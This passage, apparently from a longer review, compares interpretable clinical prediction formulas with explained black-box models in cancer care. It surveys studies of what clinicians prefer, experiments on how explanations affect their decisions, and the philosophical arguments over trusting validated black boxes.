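A face is even harder to reduce to a formula. In *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*, Haugg, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a network to fill in hidden parts of faces, using more than 40 million ordinary photographs. They then adapted it to predict survival, using 34,389 photographs of patients having radiotherapy at Harvard hospitals.

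The C-index was 0.72 on 3,822 other patients from the same hospitals. The quarter of patients with the highest scores had 3.2 times the hazard of the lowest quarter, after adjustment for factors such as age, cancer site and whether treatment aimed at a cure. The final version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in October 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *看面相断生死，AI居然真做到了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 64 of the 122 patients with extremely high scores died within 90 days, compared with 20 of the 975 with the lowest scores. A doctor who withheld treatment from everyone in the top group because they expected an early death would have been wrong about the other 58.

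The score was a weaker predictor among Dutch patients than at Harvard. After adjustment for other factors, a difference of 0.5 in the score multiplied the hazard by 2.2 at Harvard but by only 1.5 among the 4,892 Dutch patients. The Dutch analysis adjusted for fewer factors, so the true gap may be larger.

Nobody knows exactly what the network detects. Maps of its attention highlight the area under the eyes and the bridge of the nose, which Haugg and colleagues connect with the sunken look that doctors have long associated with approaching death. The preprint also reports higher risk scores for women (0.357) than for men (0.214), which is puzzling because men with cancer generally do worse. The model may be wrong about sex, the mix of cancers may explain the difference, or the labels may be swapped in the preprint. A reader could look up the weight for sex in a Cox formula, but to check this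 network, somebody would have to compare its predictions with the deaths among men and women.

The developers found no significant effect of make-up, lighting or facial expression on a companion model that estimates age, but they still warn that lighting and expression can affect accuracy. Rice (2026) reports in *AI analyzes a single photo to predict cancer patients' risk of death* that outside experts say the technology is not ready for clinical use.

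### Is a good trial enough?

Alex John London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that patients often need accurate predictions more than readable ones. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it was effective. The earlier radiotherapy example supports London, because reading that model would not have revealed the harm, but a randomised trial could have.

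The opposing worry is that a trial validates a model only for patients like those in it. Borra and colleagues describe a study of 5,478 prostate MRI scans from 13 European centres. Models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUC when tested on others. That loss is nearly as large as the breast cancer test's lead over Oncotype DX. An oncologist who receives a single score cannot detect it.

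A clinician can notice some mismatches without understanding the model. If the validation covered only men who had radiotherapy, she can see that her patient is having surgery instead. The dangerous mismatches are those that don't appear in the notes, such as a new stain that makes every slide pinker. A pathologist grading by eye would probably allow for the colour, but a network might raise every patient's score.

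A readable model helps here mainly when a person can check its inputs. If a concept model reports dead tissue on a slide where the pathologist sees none, she knows something is wrong with that prediction. Seeing Kestrel's 303 million weights would not help her spot such an error. PREDICT's errors showed that users can't always tell from a readable formula when a prediction is wrong.

For a patient who clearly resembles those in the trials, there is a strong case for using a well-tested black box, which would be a better choice than an unvalidated readable model. For everyone else, hospitals need other safeguards. A laboratory that changes its scanner can scan the same 50 slides on the old and new machines and compare the scores. The FDA's authorisation of ArteraAI Prostate includes a plan for adding new scanners, so the problem is handled through testing rather than left to each doctor's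 judgement. Such a check would not catch a rare type of tumour that was missing from the network's training data, so a pathologist still has to look at the slide.

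## Why do clinicians say they prefer readable formulas?

Researchers often write that doctors distrust black boxes and would rather have a model they can read. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, a paper on radiotherapy for breast cancer, says only that "it has been argued" that clinicians may feel uncomfortable with black-box recommendations. When asked directly, most clinicians say they want reasons for a prediction, but researchers have seldom offered them a readable model and an unreadable one together. In two small studies that did, clinicians tended to prefer the explanation of the black box.

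### A choice between two readable scores

The clearest preference comes from the AgentScore panel. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues showed 18 clinicians from six countries four checklists in which every item counts for one point. They paired each checklist with a FasterRisk score for the same task, with items of different weights. The researchers told the clinicians to assume that both predicted equally well. In 81% of the 72 comparisons, the clinicians preferred to deploy the checklist. They also thought it was closer to the reasoning in clinical guidelines (85%) and easier to use under time pressure (71%).

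Both options were readable, so the result says nothing about black boxes. None of the four tasks involved cancer.

The scores differed in more than their weights. Clinicians liked the checklists' use of ratios such as heart rate divided by blood pressure, which doctors already use to recognise shock, and some may have chosen a checklist for that reason alone. They also commented on FasterRisk weights such as 3 and 5, but the team's accuracy tests had limited FasterRisk to weights of −1, 0 and 1, so the clinicians were apparently judging scores that those tests didn't cover.

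The published p-values were calculated as if the 72 judgements were independent, but only 18 clinicians made them. Their overall preferences are more convincing evidence. Twelve chose the checklists, one chose the weighted scores and five chose neither. If the 13 with a preference had picked at random, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 300 tries.

The panel's answers about trust are more relevant to black boxes. On a five-point scale, the clinicians rated their trust in an AI-generated score at 2.72 on average. The average rose to 4.39 when the question specified that the score had been externally validated on 50,000 patients. Asking the two questions together may have exaggerated the difference, but the score's form was the same in both, so the extra trust came from evidence that it worked.

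### Readable models next to explained black boxes

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* They asked ten doctors in Pavia, Italy, about two models from the ALFABETO project that predict whether a COVID-19 patient needs a hospital bed. One was a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that is interpretable by design. The other was a black box made of many small decision trees. They explained the black box with SHAP and with AraucanaXAI, which fits a single small tree around one patient.

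Each doctor rated all three explanations for ten patients. SHAP was the favourite in 72% of the ratings by infectious disease specialists and 44% of those by emergency doctors, or 58% overall. The Bayesian network ranked last for both ease of understanding and help with the decision. Two of the doctors, who thought aloud as they worked, spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and 20 to 30 seconds on the network, which they often skipped.

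The study shows that a model can be interpretable by design and still seem harder to follow than a bar chart explaining a black box. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that their training video may not have explained the Bayesian network well enough. The study also doesn't show how the Nottingham index would have done, since clinicians can work out the index by hand but nobody would do that with a Bayesian network of this size.

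For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians from fields including oncology, surgery and general practice. They used a toy example to present SHAP scores, counterfactuals (the smallest change to a patient's data that would change the prediction) and a readable model made of short weighted rules. The clinicians clearly tended to prefer the SHAP scores, because they could understand the scores at a glance.

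Some distrusted this simplicity, and one called it almost "not believable" for a complex decision. The rules made predictions more believable and gave a sense of control. But two interviewees thought a long list of rules might be too complicated to use on the spot. Only one said developers should always start with simple models and move to complex ones if the simple ones fail.

Preferences vary just as much for medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found 18 studies that asked clinicians to rank explanation methods, 14 of which found a clear preference. In the largest study, clinicians preferred counterfactuals to LIME. Elsewhere, clinicians found explanations based on named concepts more clinically relevant than heatmap methods, and in a study of prostate MRI, radiologists rated every method poorly. *How Best to Explain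 Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* still calls it unclear which kinds of explanation clinicians value most.

### What cancer doctors ask for

The lymphoma thesis by Tomasson and Westerkull also includes interviews with seven physicians, including one oncologist and three medical interns. The interviews were about AI decision support in general, not the lymphoma models. Many of the physicians said they would choose a slightly less accurate model with explanations for its predictions over a highly accurate black box.

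That is the strongest statement in these studies that clinicians would give up accuracy for understanding, but the physicians were not asking for a formula. They were shown bar charts of feature importance and heatmaps. They did not want technical detail about the algorithm, and they preferred a rough idea of each factor's influence to exact numbers, which many considered clinically irrelevant. A Cox formula is made up of exact numbers. "Slightly less accurate" also had no figure attached, so we can't tell whether they would have given up 0.01 of AUC or 0.10.

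Another team interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about a planned tool to detect early cachexia, a dangerous wasting of muscle and fat, from lung cancer patients' PET/CT scans. Seven said an explanation was essential, and four said it would be nice to have. The researchers then showed them a SHAP chart for an imaginary patient, with inputs such as the size of particular muscles and the pancreas.

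Most of the clinicians recognised the names of these body parts, but ten said they couldn't use the chart to judge whether the prediction was valid. These included the oncologists and palliative care doctors, who had asked for this explanation and would have to act on the prediction and discuss it with the patient. The only two who said they could use the chart were nuclear medicine specialists, who read scans but don't treat these patients.

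A readable formula with the same inputs would have had the same problem. If it gave a weight of −0.3 to the volume of the iliopsoas, a hip muscle, an oncologist who never uses that measurement could do the multiplication but couldn't judge whether the weight was reasonable.

In the survey most relevant to oncology, by Binuya and colleagues, few of the 146 clinicians cared about a model's exact specification. This also gives little support to the idea that cancer doctors want to read the formula.

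### Would a calculator do?

A free online calculator that clearly lists its inputs would address most of the reasons clinicians give for wanting to understand a model, even if the model itself were a black box.

One reason is that clinicians want to check the result. A clinician in the cachexia interviews wanted to know what had caused an alert in case someone had entered the patient's weight wrongly. To catch such a mistake, doctors only need the calculator to show the values it used and let them change those values. Checking the calculator itself, as Wolbink and colleagues did for PREDICT, requires the formula. All doctors benefit if a statistician does this, though few will ever do it themselves.

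Doctors also want to allow for facts the model lacks. Two of Röber and colleagues' interviewees worried that the data were missing "soft features", such as a patient's wishes and beliefs. A doctor can find such gaps from the list of inputs alone, which shows, for example, that PREDICT leaves out other illnesses. The formula adds little, because it doesn't show how much a missing illness should change the estimate.

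When a model reads images, a list of its inputs doesn't show which features affected its estimate. Suppose a network estimates a woman's risk of recurrence at 12% from her slide, and the pathologist notices many immune cells, a good sign. If the oncologist lowers the estimate because of those cells, they may be counted twice, because the 12% may already reflect them. A formula based on named features would show whether immune cells were included. This is a good reason to prefer a readable model, or at least one with a readable last step.

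Several clinicians said they needed an explanation to give to patients. But a patient deciding about chemotherapy mostly needs to know her risk with and without it, which a calculator can show. If she asks why her risk is high, the doctor can change one input at a time and tell her how the estimate changes.

Of the reasons clinicians give for preferring readable formulas, only being able to work without software requires a short score, a checklist or a printed chart. This matters in clinics with few computers or an unreliable connection. Elsewhere its importance is less clear, even to people who like checklists. The AgentScore panel rated the importance of being able to remember a score at 3.22 out of 5, barely above neutral, and was fairly willing to do mental arithmetic (3.89).

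Clinicians' concern about responsibility is harder to address. One of the Dutch clinicians asked how a doctor could feel comfortable taking responsibility for a decision "when it's not your own thought". A physician in Tomasson and Westerkull's study called the explanation "a safety net" because it gives the doctor something to review. A calculator doesn't meet this need, and a formula may not either, since the Nottingham index's weights come from patients' records, not from the reasoning of the doctor who uses it.

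Doctors already take responsibility for treatment based on laboratory results they can't recalculate. Three of the eight Dutch clinicians who discussed trust said that trust comes automatically once a device has been tested and certified. A doctor responsible for a decision needs good reasons to follow or override the model for a particular patient. A formula provides such reasons when it reveals a wrong input or an important omission. When everything looks normal, the doctor has to judge by the model's record on similar patients.

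Finally, habit can lead clinicians to favour any kind of model, including a black box. Two of the Dutch clinicians admitted that they might prefer SHAP because they had seen it before. An emergency doctor in Pavia liked the small trees because they resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors have in their heads.

Habit is also a poor guide in prognosis. A doctor who uses a tool to detect infections finds out within days whether it was right. An oncologist who gives a woman a ten-year risk of 12% in 2026 has to wait until 2036, and even then her outcome alone is weak evidence of whether the estimate was correct.

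### Is it enough that a model works?

Philosophers disagree about whether doctors should want readable models. London, who used the example of aspirin to defend black boxes, argues that less accurate predictions put patients at risk. He says a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that some other benefit makes up for that risk.

In a related argument from 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma held that a doctor can be justified in believing a black box because of evidence from outside it: validation, robustness tests, its record in earlier use, and expert knowledge. Transparency may help, but it may not be enough to justify trust. Grote (2023) summarises and criticises their view in *The Allure of Simplicity*.

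Grote objects that a model's accuracy may not carry over from one hospital to another, even in the same city, whereas a drug's effect is often assumed to carry over if the trial included the relevant kinds of patients. For example, a model that had beaten specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease during development could not use many of the eye photographs taken in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Grote adds that good average performance doesn't show that a model is right about a particular patient.

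These are good reasons not to rely on a single trial, but weaker reasons to prefer a readable formula, because formulas also fail in new places, as PREDICT did among older Dutch women. Grote argues more convincingly that deep networks are especially vulnerable to this because they have so many inputs. A hospital can check that it measures tumour size and grade in the usual way, but it can't do the same for every pixel in an image.

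Grote also finds Durán and Jongsma's conditions too vague. They define a reliable model as one that is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a poor existing one would count as reliable. A hospital needs to know how well calibrated a model must be, and for which patients.

Grote does not reject interpretable models, despite the paper's title. Scientists and philosophers tend to prefer simple theories because they seem more elegant or closer to the truth, but Grote thinks medicine needs better reasons. Grote doubts that simple models alone will be feasible, and favours deep networks with interpretable parts, such as one that reads mammograms by reasoning from cases, as radiologists do. Grote also cites experiments in which people struggled to spot errors even in quite simple readable models, because they had too much information to take in.

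The doubt about whether readable formulas are feasible is convincing for scans and slides, but much less convincing for tables of clinical data, where these formulas usually predict almost as well as black boxes.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply to London in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. Their most practical argument is that an accurate model helps nobody if doctors ignore it. If enough clinicians reject black boxes, developers have reason to build interpretable models, even if the clinicians' objection is only prejudice.

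In the earlier chemotherapy example, the formula had an AUC of 0.75 and a net benefit of 0.074, while the black box had an AUC of 0.77 and a net benefit of 0.080. Suppose doctors always follow the formula but ignore the black box for some women and give all of those women chemotherapy, which has a net benefit of zero. The formula then does more good if they ignore the black box for more than 7.5% of women. If doctors instead used their own judgement for those women, and that judgement had a net benefit of 0.060, they would have to ignore the black box for more than about 30% of women before the formula did more good.

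So the argument can succeed when the difference in accuracy is small, if doctors do ignore black boxes more often than readable formulas. Hatherley and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice when they find it opaque, and that experts are especially likely to reject such advice. But in oncology, doctors widely use Oncotype DX even though they can't recalculate a patient's score, and an American guideline panel has accepted the ArteraAI test. Good validation may affect whether a model gets used more than readability does.

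There is also a gap between this argument and what clinicians said in the interviews. Most asked for explanations, and many were happy with SHAP charts. If developers should give doctors what they want, a black box with a SHAP chart might do. Hatherley and colleagues can't easily accept that, because they argue that post-hoc explanations are incomplete and add uncertainty of their own. (Hatherley has since co-written the 2025 defence of such explanations.)

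Their other main argument, which doesn't depend on what doctors like, is that a more accurate prediction improves a patient's health only if somebody interprets it correctly and acts on it. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore lead to better results. They conclude that always putting accuracy first may be a lethal prejudice too. That is possible, but only a comparison of the decisions doctors make with each kind of model could establish it.

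Patients may see the matter differently from doctors. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a study of citizens' juries, in which ordinary people heard the arguments and then gave a verdict. The jurors were less likely to value an explanation above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. This supports London's view that patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows how it works.

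### How strong is the finding?

The AgentScore panel and the four interview and questionnaire studies described here involved 59 clinicians. Only 21 of them, in Pavia and the Netherlands, saw a readable model next to explanations of a black box, and both groups leaned towards SHAP. The readable models they saw, a Bayesian network and a toy set of rules, were not cancer formulas. Seven other clinicians considered giving up accuracy for an explanation, but had no actual models to compare.

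The clinicians were also not a random sample. Röber and colleagues recruited theirs through personal networks and word of mouth, and note that people with strong opinions about AI are more likely to accept an interview. Oncologists were a small minority in these studies. Binuya and colleagues' survey was larger and about cancer, but they did not ask clinicians to choose between a readable model and a black box.

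This evidence supports the claim that clinicians often want to know what a prediction is based on, but not the much stronger claim that they often prefer readable formulas to black boxes. To test the stronger claim, researchers could give a few hundred oncologists the same patients' details, with risks from PREDICT for half the patients and from an XGBoost model with a SHAP chart for the other half. Each oncologist would be told how accurate both tools were, use both, and then choose one to keep.

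## Do clinicians decide better with a transparent or explained model?

Oncologists may prefer a tool that doesn't improve their decisions. Researchers have also tested decisions, mostly with written cases instead of real patients. In these experiments, a good prediction usually helps, but explaining it or showing people how the model works has added little and has seldom helped them notice when the model is wrong.

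### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Appropriate reliance, which means following a model only when it is right, matters most to patients. Many studies instead measure whether clinicians like a model, trust it, or follow it regardless of whether it is right.

Clinicians can like an explanation without understanding it. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study, professionals who treat heart disease strongly supported SHAP charts, although one admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on prescribing that found no correlation between how well people said they understood the explanations and how much the explanations changed their behaviour.

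To measure following, researchers often ask for an estimate before and after the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk at 10%, the model predicts 30%, and she revises her estimate to 25%. Her weight of advice is 0.75, because she moved 15 of the 20 percentage points between her estimate and the model's. The score is the same whether the true risk is 30%, in which case the advice improved her estimate, or 10%, in which case it made a correct estimate wrong.

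An invented example shows how much this can matter. A model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Doctors see the advice alone or with one of two explanations:

| | Correct advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Explanation A | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
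| Explanation B | 66 | 4 | 70 | 82 |

Explanation A would do better in a study of acceptance, but doctors make more correct decisions with B. Doctors who always followed the model would get 80 right, also more than with explanation A. So if a model is more accurate than the doctors using it, persuading them to follow it more often can help even if they never catch an error. To tell A from B, an experiment has to include cases where the model is wrong and count them separately.

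### A biased model, with and without heatmaps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested how a model's predictions, with or without heatmaps, affected the diagnoses of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of those six cases used a sound model, and the other three used a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

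In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. With AI it changed as follows:

| | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
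| Sound model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The large fall is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own better judgement. The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 lost points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss. The extra 1.5 points they added with the sound model could easily be chance too.

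Taken at face value, these figures mean that AI without heatmaps would lower average accuracy if it were biased in more than about a fifth of cases. AI with heatmaps would do so if it were biased in more than about a third.

The heatmaps showed the model's fault by highlighting bones when the question was about lungs, but most of the clinicians who were misled did not recognize it. Sarah Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The result may not carry over to models that use tables of clinical data, because a bar chart that attributed most of a pneumonia prediction to "aged 80 or over" might have been a much plainer warning.

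### Tests in cancer care

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022) tested bar charts of this kind. Their tool, CORONET, helps clinicians decide whether a cancer patient with COVID-19 needs to be admitted to hospital. It is a random forest that predicts severity on a scale from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge for scores below 1. The 23 participants, who ranged from a newly qualified doctor to consultants, first judged five invented patients with only the score and the recommendation. They then judged five more with a SHAP chart and a plot comparing each patient with earlier patients.

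Each set included one patient whom CORONET wrongly recommended sending home. One of these patients was a man who had received chemotherapy for lymphoma three days earlier. His kidneys were working poorly, and he had tumour lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells release their contents into the blood. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, so its recommendation did not account for this emergency, which a clinician should have recognised.

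Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias, helped clinicians when they were unsure, and taught less experienced clinicians about the disease. But for a significant number of participants, the explanations encouraged over-reliance, partly by confirming what they already believed, and made the tool more work to use. The explanations also did little to help clinicians understand the model's limitations.

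The finding about automation bias is hard to rely on because it compares two different faulty cases, one shown without an explanation and one with, and all the clinicians saw the cases in the same order. The second case may have been easier to recognise as faulty, or the clinicians may have become warier of the tool by then.

SHAP would not help much with the lymphoma patient because it attributes a prediction to the model's inputs and can't show a danger that the model leaves out. A note on the screen that CORONET does not account for complications of chemotherapy would probably have been more useful than the chart.

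Tirtha Chanda and colleagues (2024) asked 116 dermatologists to judge images of skin lesions for melanoma, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation that named and marked the features behind the diagnosis. The explanations raised the doctors' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not clearly improve accuracy compared with the AI's diagnosis alone. This is worrying because a doctor who is surer of a wrong diagnosis is less likely to ask a colleague or order another test.

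Adding an explanation in ordinary sentences to an AI prediction may not help clinicians decide better. DHInsights reports a study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy improved by 25.8% with an AI prediction alone and by 17.7% when a language model also explained it, though the difference was not statistically significant. The clinicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement.

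### Explanations that doctors accept

The trial with the most favorable result for explanations measured how much clinicians accepted a system's advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about written cases, saw the system's advice, and decided again. The advice was shown alone, with SHAP, or with SHAP and a clinical explanation. They accepted it most when it included the clinical explanation.

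The effect was large for senior doctors, whose average weight of advice was 0.34 with only the result, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical explanation. In surgical departments, the averages were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, and these differences could be due to chance.

The trial's measure of acceptance does not show whether the decisions were correct. If the system had recommended blood for patients who didn't need it, the most persuasive explanation would have led to the most unnecessary transfusions. A hospital could learn from this trial how to present a well-tested system so that doctors use it, but it would need other evidence that the explanation makes the system safer.

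*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* measured doctors' accuracy, which was highest when they got advice that was labelled as coming from an AI and marked on the image. But all the advice in the experiment was correct, so following it always gave the right answer.

Rago and colleagues looked at what makes an explanation seem clear. They used QCancer, a regression formula with public code that estimates the chance that a patient with certain symptoms has an undiagnosed cancer. Every participant saw SHAP values in a chart, and also explanations from a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which resets one input at a time to a healthy value and reports how far the risk changes. Occlusion-1 appeared as a chart for half of the participants and as text for the other half. The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, rated how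 well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10:

| | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

For the public, switching from a SHAP chart to an Occlusion-1 chart made no difference, but presenting Occlusion-1 as text added about a point. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often more important than content. The students' results support this less well. The students understood the Occlusion-1 chart and text about equally, and they trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart, which differed in content. The comparison is also incomplete because the study had no text version of SHAP.

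Participants were then tested on their actual understanding by choosing the correct description of the percentages from four options. Only the students did reliably better than guessing, and only for Occlusion-1. One of the sample explanations shows how easily the percentages can be misread. QCancer gives a 65-year-old woman a 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. According to the explanation, difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.8%, her age by 28.7%, indigestion by 22.1%, heavy smoking by 17.7% and loss of appetite by 11.3%. These add up to more than 110%. Each figure correctly describes what would happen if that one fact changed, but a reader who takes the figures for shares of the 31.9% will be confused.

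Nobody in this study made a medical decision, so it can't show whether the clearer format would improve one.

### People who can see the formula

The best-controlled evidence on readable models comes from people pricing flats. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated what flats in New York had sold for, using a formula that added up either two or eight weighted inputs. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers chose the flats so that almost all the predicted prices were the same in every group, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

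People who saw the two-input formula were better at predicting its output, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary flats, they did not follow it more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box followed theirs, although doing so would have made them more accurate.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula's weights corrected this price less than those who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new people and lower prices, found the same. For a less unusual flat, with two bathrooms, the groups moved away from the formula's price by similar amounts, but people who saw the weights still ended up further from the true price.

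Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, because people busy with the weights may not notice that a flat is unusual. In the third experiment, participants priced every flat before they saw the formula, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

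If doctors behave the same way, an oncologist reading PREDICT's weights for grade and lymph nodes might pay less attention to the patient's heart failure, which the formula leaves out. Asking her for her own estimate first, or displaying a warning about the heart failure, could help more than showing the weights. But the experiments' participants were not experts on flats, while oncologists know a great deal about cancer, and one Dutch clinician in an earlier survey noticed PREDICT's gap without help. The experiments are good evidence against assuming that a readable formula makes its errors easy to see, but weaker evidence that it makes oncologists worse at seeing them.

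### Doctors with a published cancer formula

In a similar test with a real cancer formula, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (*Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, 2022) gave 157 English family doctors (GPs) 20 written cases of possible bowel cancer. For each case, the GPs estimated the risk and said how likely they were to refer the patient urgently. They then saw the estimate from the formula, QCancer, without being told its name, and could change their answers.

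The GPs changed their inclination to refer in 26% of cases and reversed their decision in 3%. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 63% to 68%. A decision counted as appropriate if the GP referred a patient whose risk was at least 3% by QCancer's own estimate, or did not refer a patient whose risk was lower. The rise therefore shows that the GPs' decisions agreed with QCancer more often, which improves care only to the extent that QCancer's estimates are accurate.

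A random half of the GPs read how QCancer's developers had built it and tested it on other patients, and how well it had performed. Of these, 90% said they would trust its estimates, and at the end they felt more positive about it than the other GPs did, but the two groups' decisions did not detectably differ. In a follow-up that Rago and colleagues describe, Bence Pálfi's team showed GPs a chart of the formula's weights for each patient. The chart did not increase the GPs' trust or their use of the estimate. This comes close to testing a readable formula with doctors, because the chart used the real coefficients instead of an approximation.

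The direction of the advice mattered much more than information about the formula. The odds that GPs would change their inclination to refer were almost three times as high when they had underestimated the risk as when they had overestimated it. One GP wrote that a low estimate "doesn't really influence" the answer "but a high likelihood does". This is understandable, since missing a cancer is worse than making an unnecessary referral. Oncologists might likewise accept a formula's result when it favours chemotherapy and ignore it when it doesn't, however readable the formula is.

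The GPs also learned from the formula. Their initial estimates differed from QCancer's by an average of 17.3 percentage points in the first session and 15.7 in the second. Half of the GPs had read nothing about how QCancer worked, so much of this learning probably came from seeing its estimates.

A tool can also fail because clinicians don't use it. Only 28 of the 157 GPs had ever used a cancer risk calculator in their own practice. In *Implementing a QCancer risk tool into general practice consultations*, Australian GPs held simulated consultations for a study of the tool, but still didn't use it in three of them.

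A much larger trial has tested published formulas in real practices. The registry entry *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (ISRCTN, 2019) describes a plan to randomise 530 English practices. Half would get software that alerts the GP when a patient's risk of one of six cancers reaches 2%. The main outcome is the share of these cancers that doctors find at an early stage. The entry, last edited in February 2025, lists the trial as completed but has no results. The trial can show whether the alerts help, but not whether the formulas' readability matters, because the other practices have no such software.

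In an older randomised trial in breast cancer, Pamela Peele and colleagues (2005) gave some women individual estimates from the prognostic calculator Adjuvant! and others a general pamphlet. Women with low-risk tumours were less likely to choose adjuvant therapy if they had seen the estimates. The estimates clearly affected real treatment, but a black box that produced the same numbers might have had the same effect.

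### Better forecasts, the same decisions

Oncologists can be willing to follow a black box that comes with no explanation. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, asked 51 American oncologists to estimate how long three invented patients with advanced lung cancer would live. The oncologists then saw a one-sentence forecast from a hypothetical algorithm and could answer again. Their accuracy was 54.9% before the forecast and about 21 percentage points higher after it.

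The wording of the forecast had a large effect:

| What the oncologists saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A range in months | +27.4 |
| A comparison with the doctor's other patients | +2.0 |
| Both | +33.4 |

But the design guaranteed that the algorithm was right. An answer counted as accurate if it was within 33% of an estimate based on a published index, and the researchers centred the algorithm's range on that estimate. For one patient, the algorithm gave 18 to 24 months, and any answer from about 14 to 28 months counted as accurate. The experiment shows that oncologists adopted the algorithm's predictions, but it can't show whether they would have rejected bad ones.

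The new forecasts hardly changed what the oncologists would do. Recommendations to discuss the patient's wishes for future care rose by 1.3 percentage points, and referrals to palliative care by 0.7. Doctors have good evidence for offering both early in advanced lung cancer, which may be why a more accurate forecast made little difference. Parikh and colleagues suggest that algorithms "prioritizing explainability" may influence decisions more, but the experiment did not test this because none of the groups received an explanation.

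Doctors would sometimes do well to follow a model more often. In *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model*, Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues (2022) compared how well a model and 74 oncologists predicted death within three months for 2,041 patients with metastatic cancer. The model did significantly better overall and in breast and digestive cancers, but not in lung cancer. An oncologist who often overrode such a model for breast cancer patients would probably make more mistakes. In that case, an explanation that only made doctors follow the model more often could still be useful, provided that somebody kept checking the model.

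### Clinicians missing from the research

Most research on explainable cancer models does not test them with clinicians. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (Barki, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review by Mohamed and colleagues of 69 studies on diagnosis, prognosis and treatment planning. Of these studies, 83% excluded clinicians, 73% excluded them from designing the system, and 87% did not rigorously assess the explanations.

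The 83% presumably counts studies that left clinicians out of development, evaluation or both, so some of these studies may have consulted clinicians at one stage. If all of them had left clinicians out entirely, the share that left them out of the design would also be at least 83%. Barki and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 62 studies of decision support, none of which had evaluated clinicians' trust or the usability of explanations in real-world settings.

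Studies that do include clinicians may include very few. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians at one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven scales. Their ratings were favourable, but the paper cautions that they are not evidence of clinical benefit.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave oncologists a readable prognostic formula or an explained black box and counted how often they followed it when it was right and when it was wrong. Such an experiment would be feasible.

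As with the flats, every oncologist should see the same predictions, so that only the presentation differs. The researchers could take one breast cancer formula and randomly assign oncologists to four versions of it:

- the predicted benefit of chemotherapy alone
- a calculator that lists the inputs and lets the doctor change them
- the prediction with a SHAP chart
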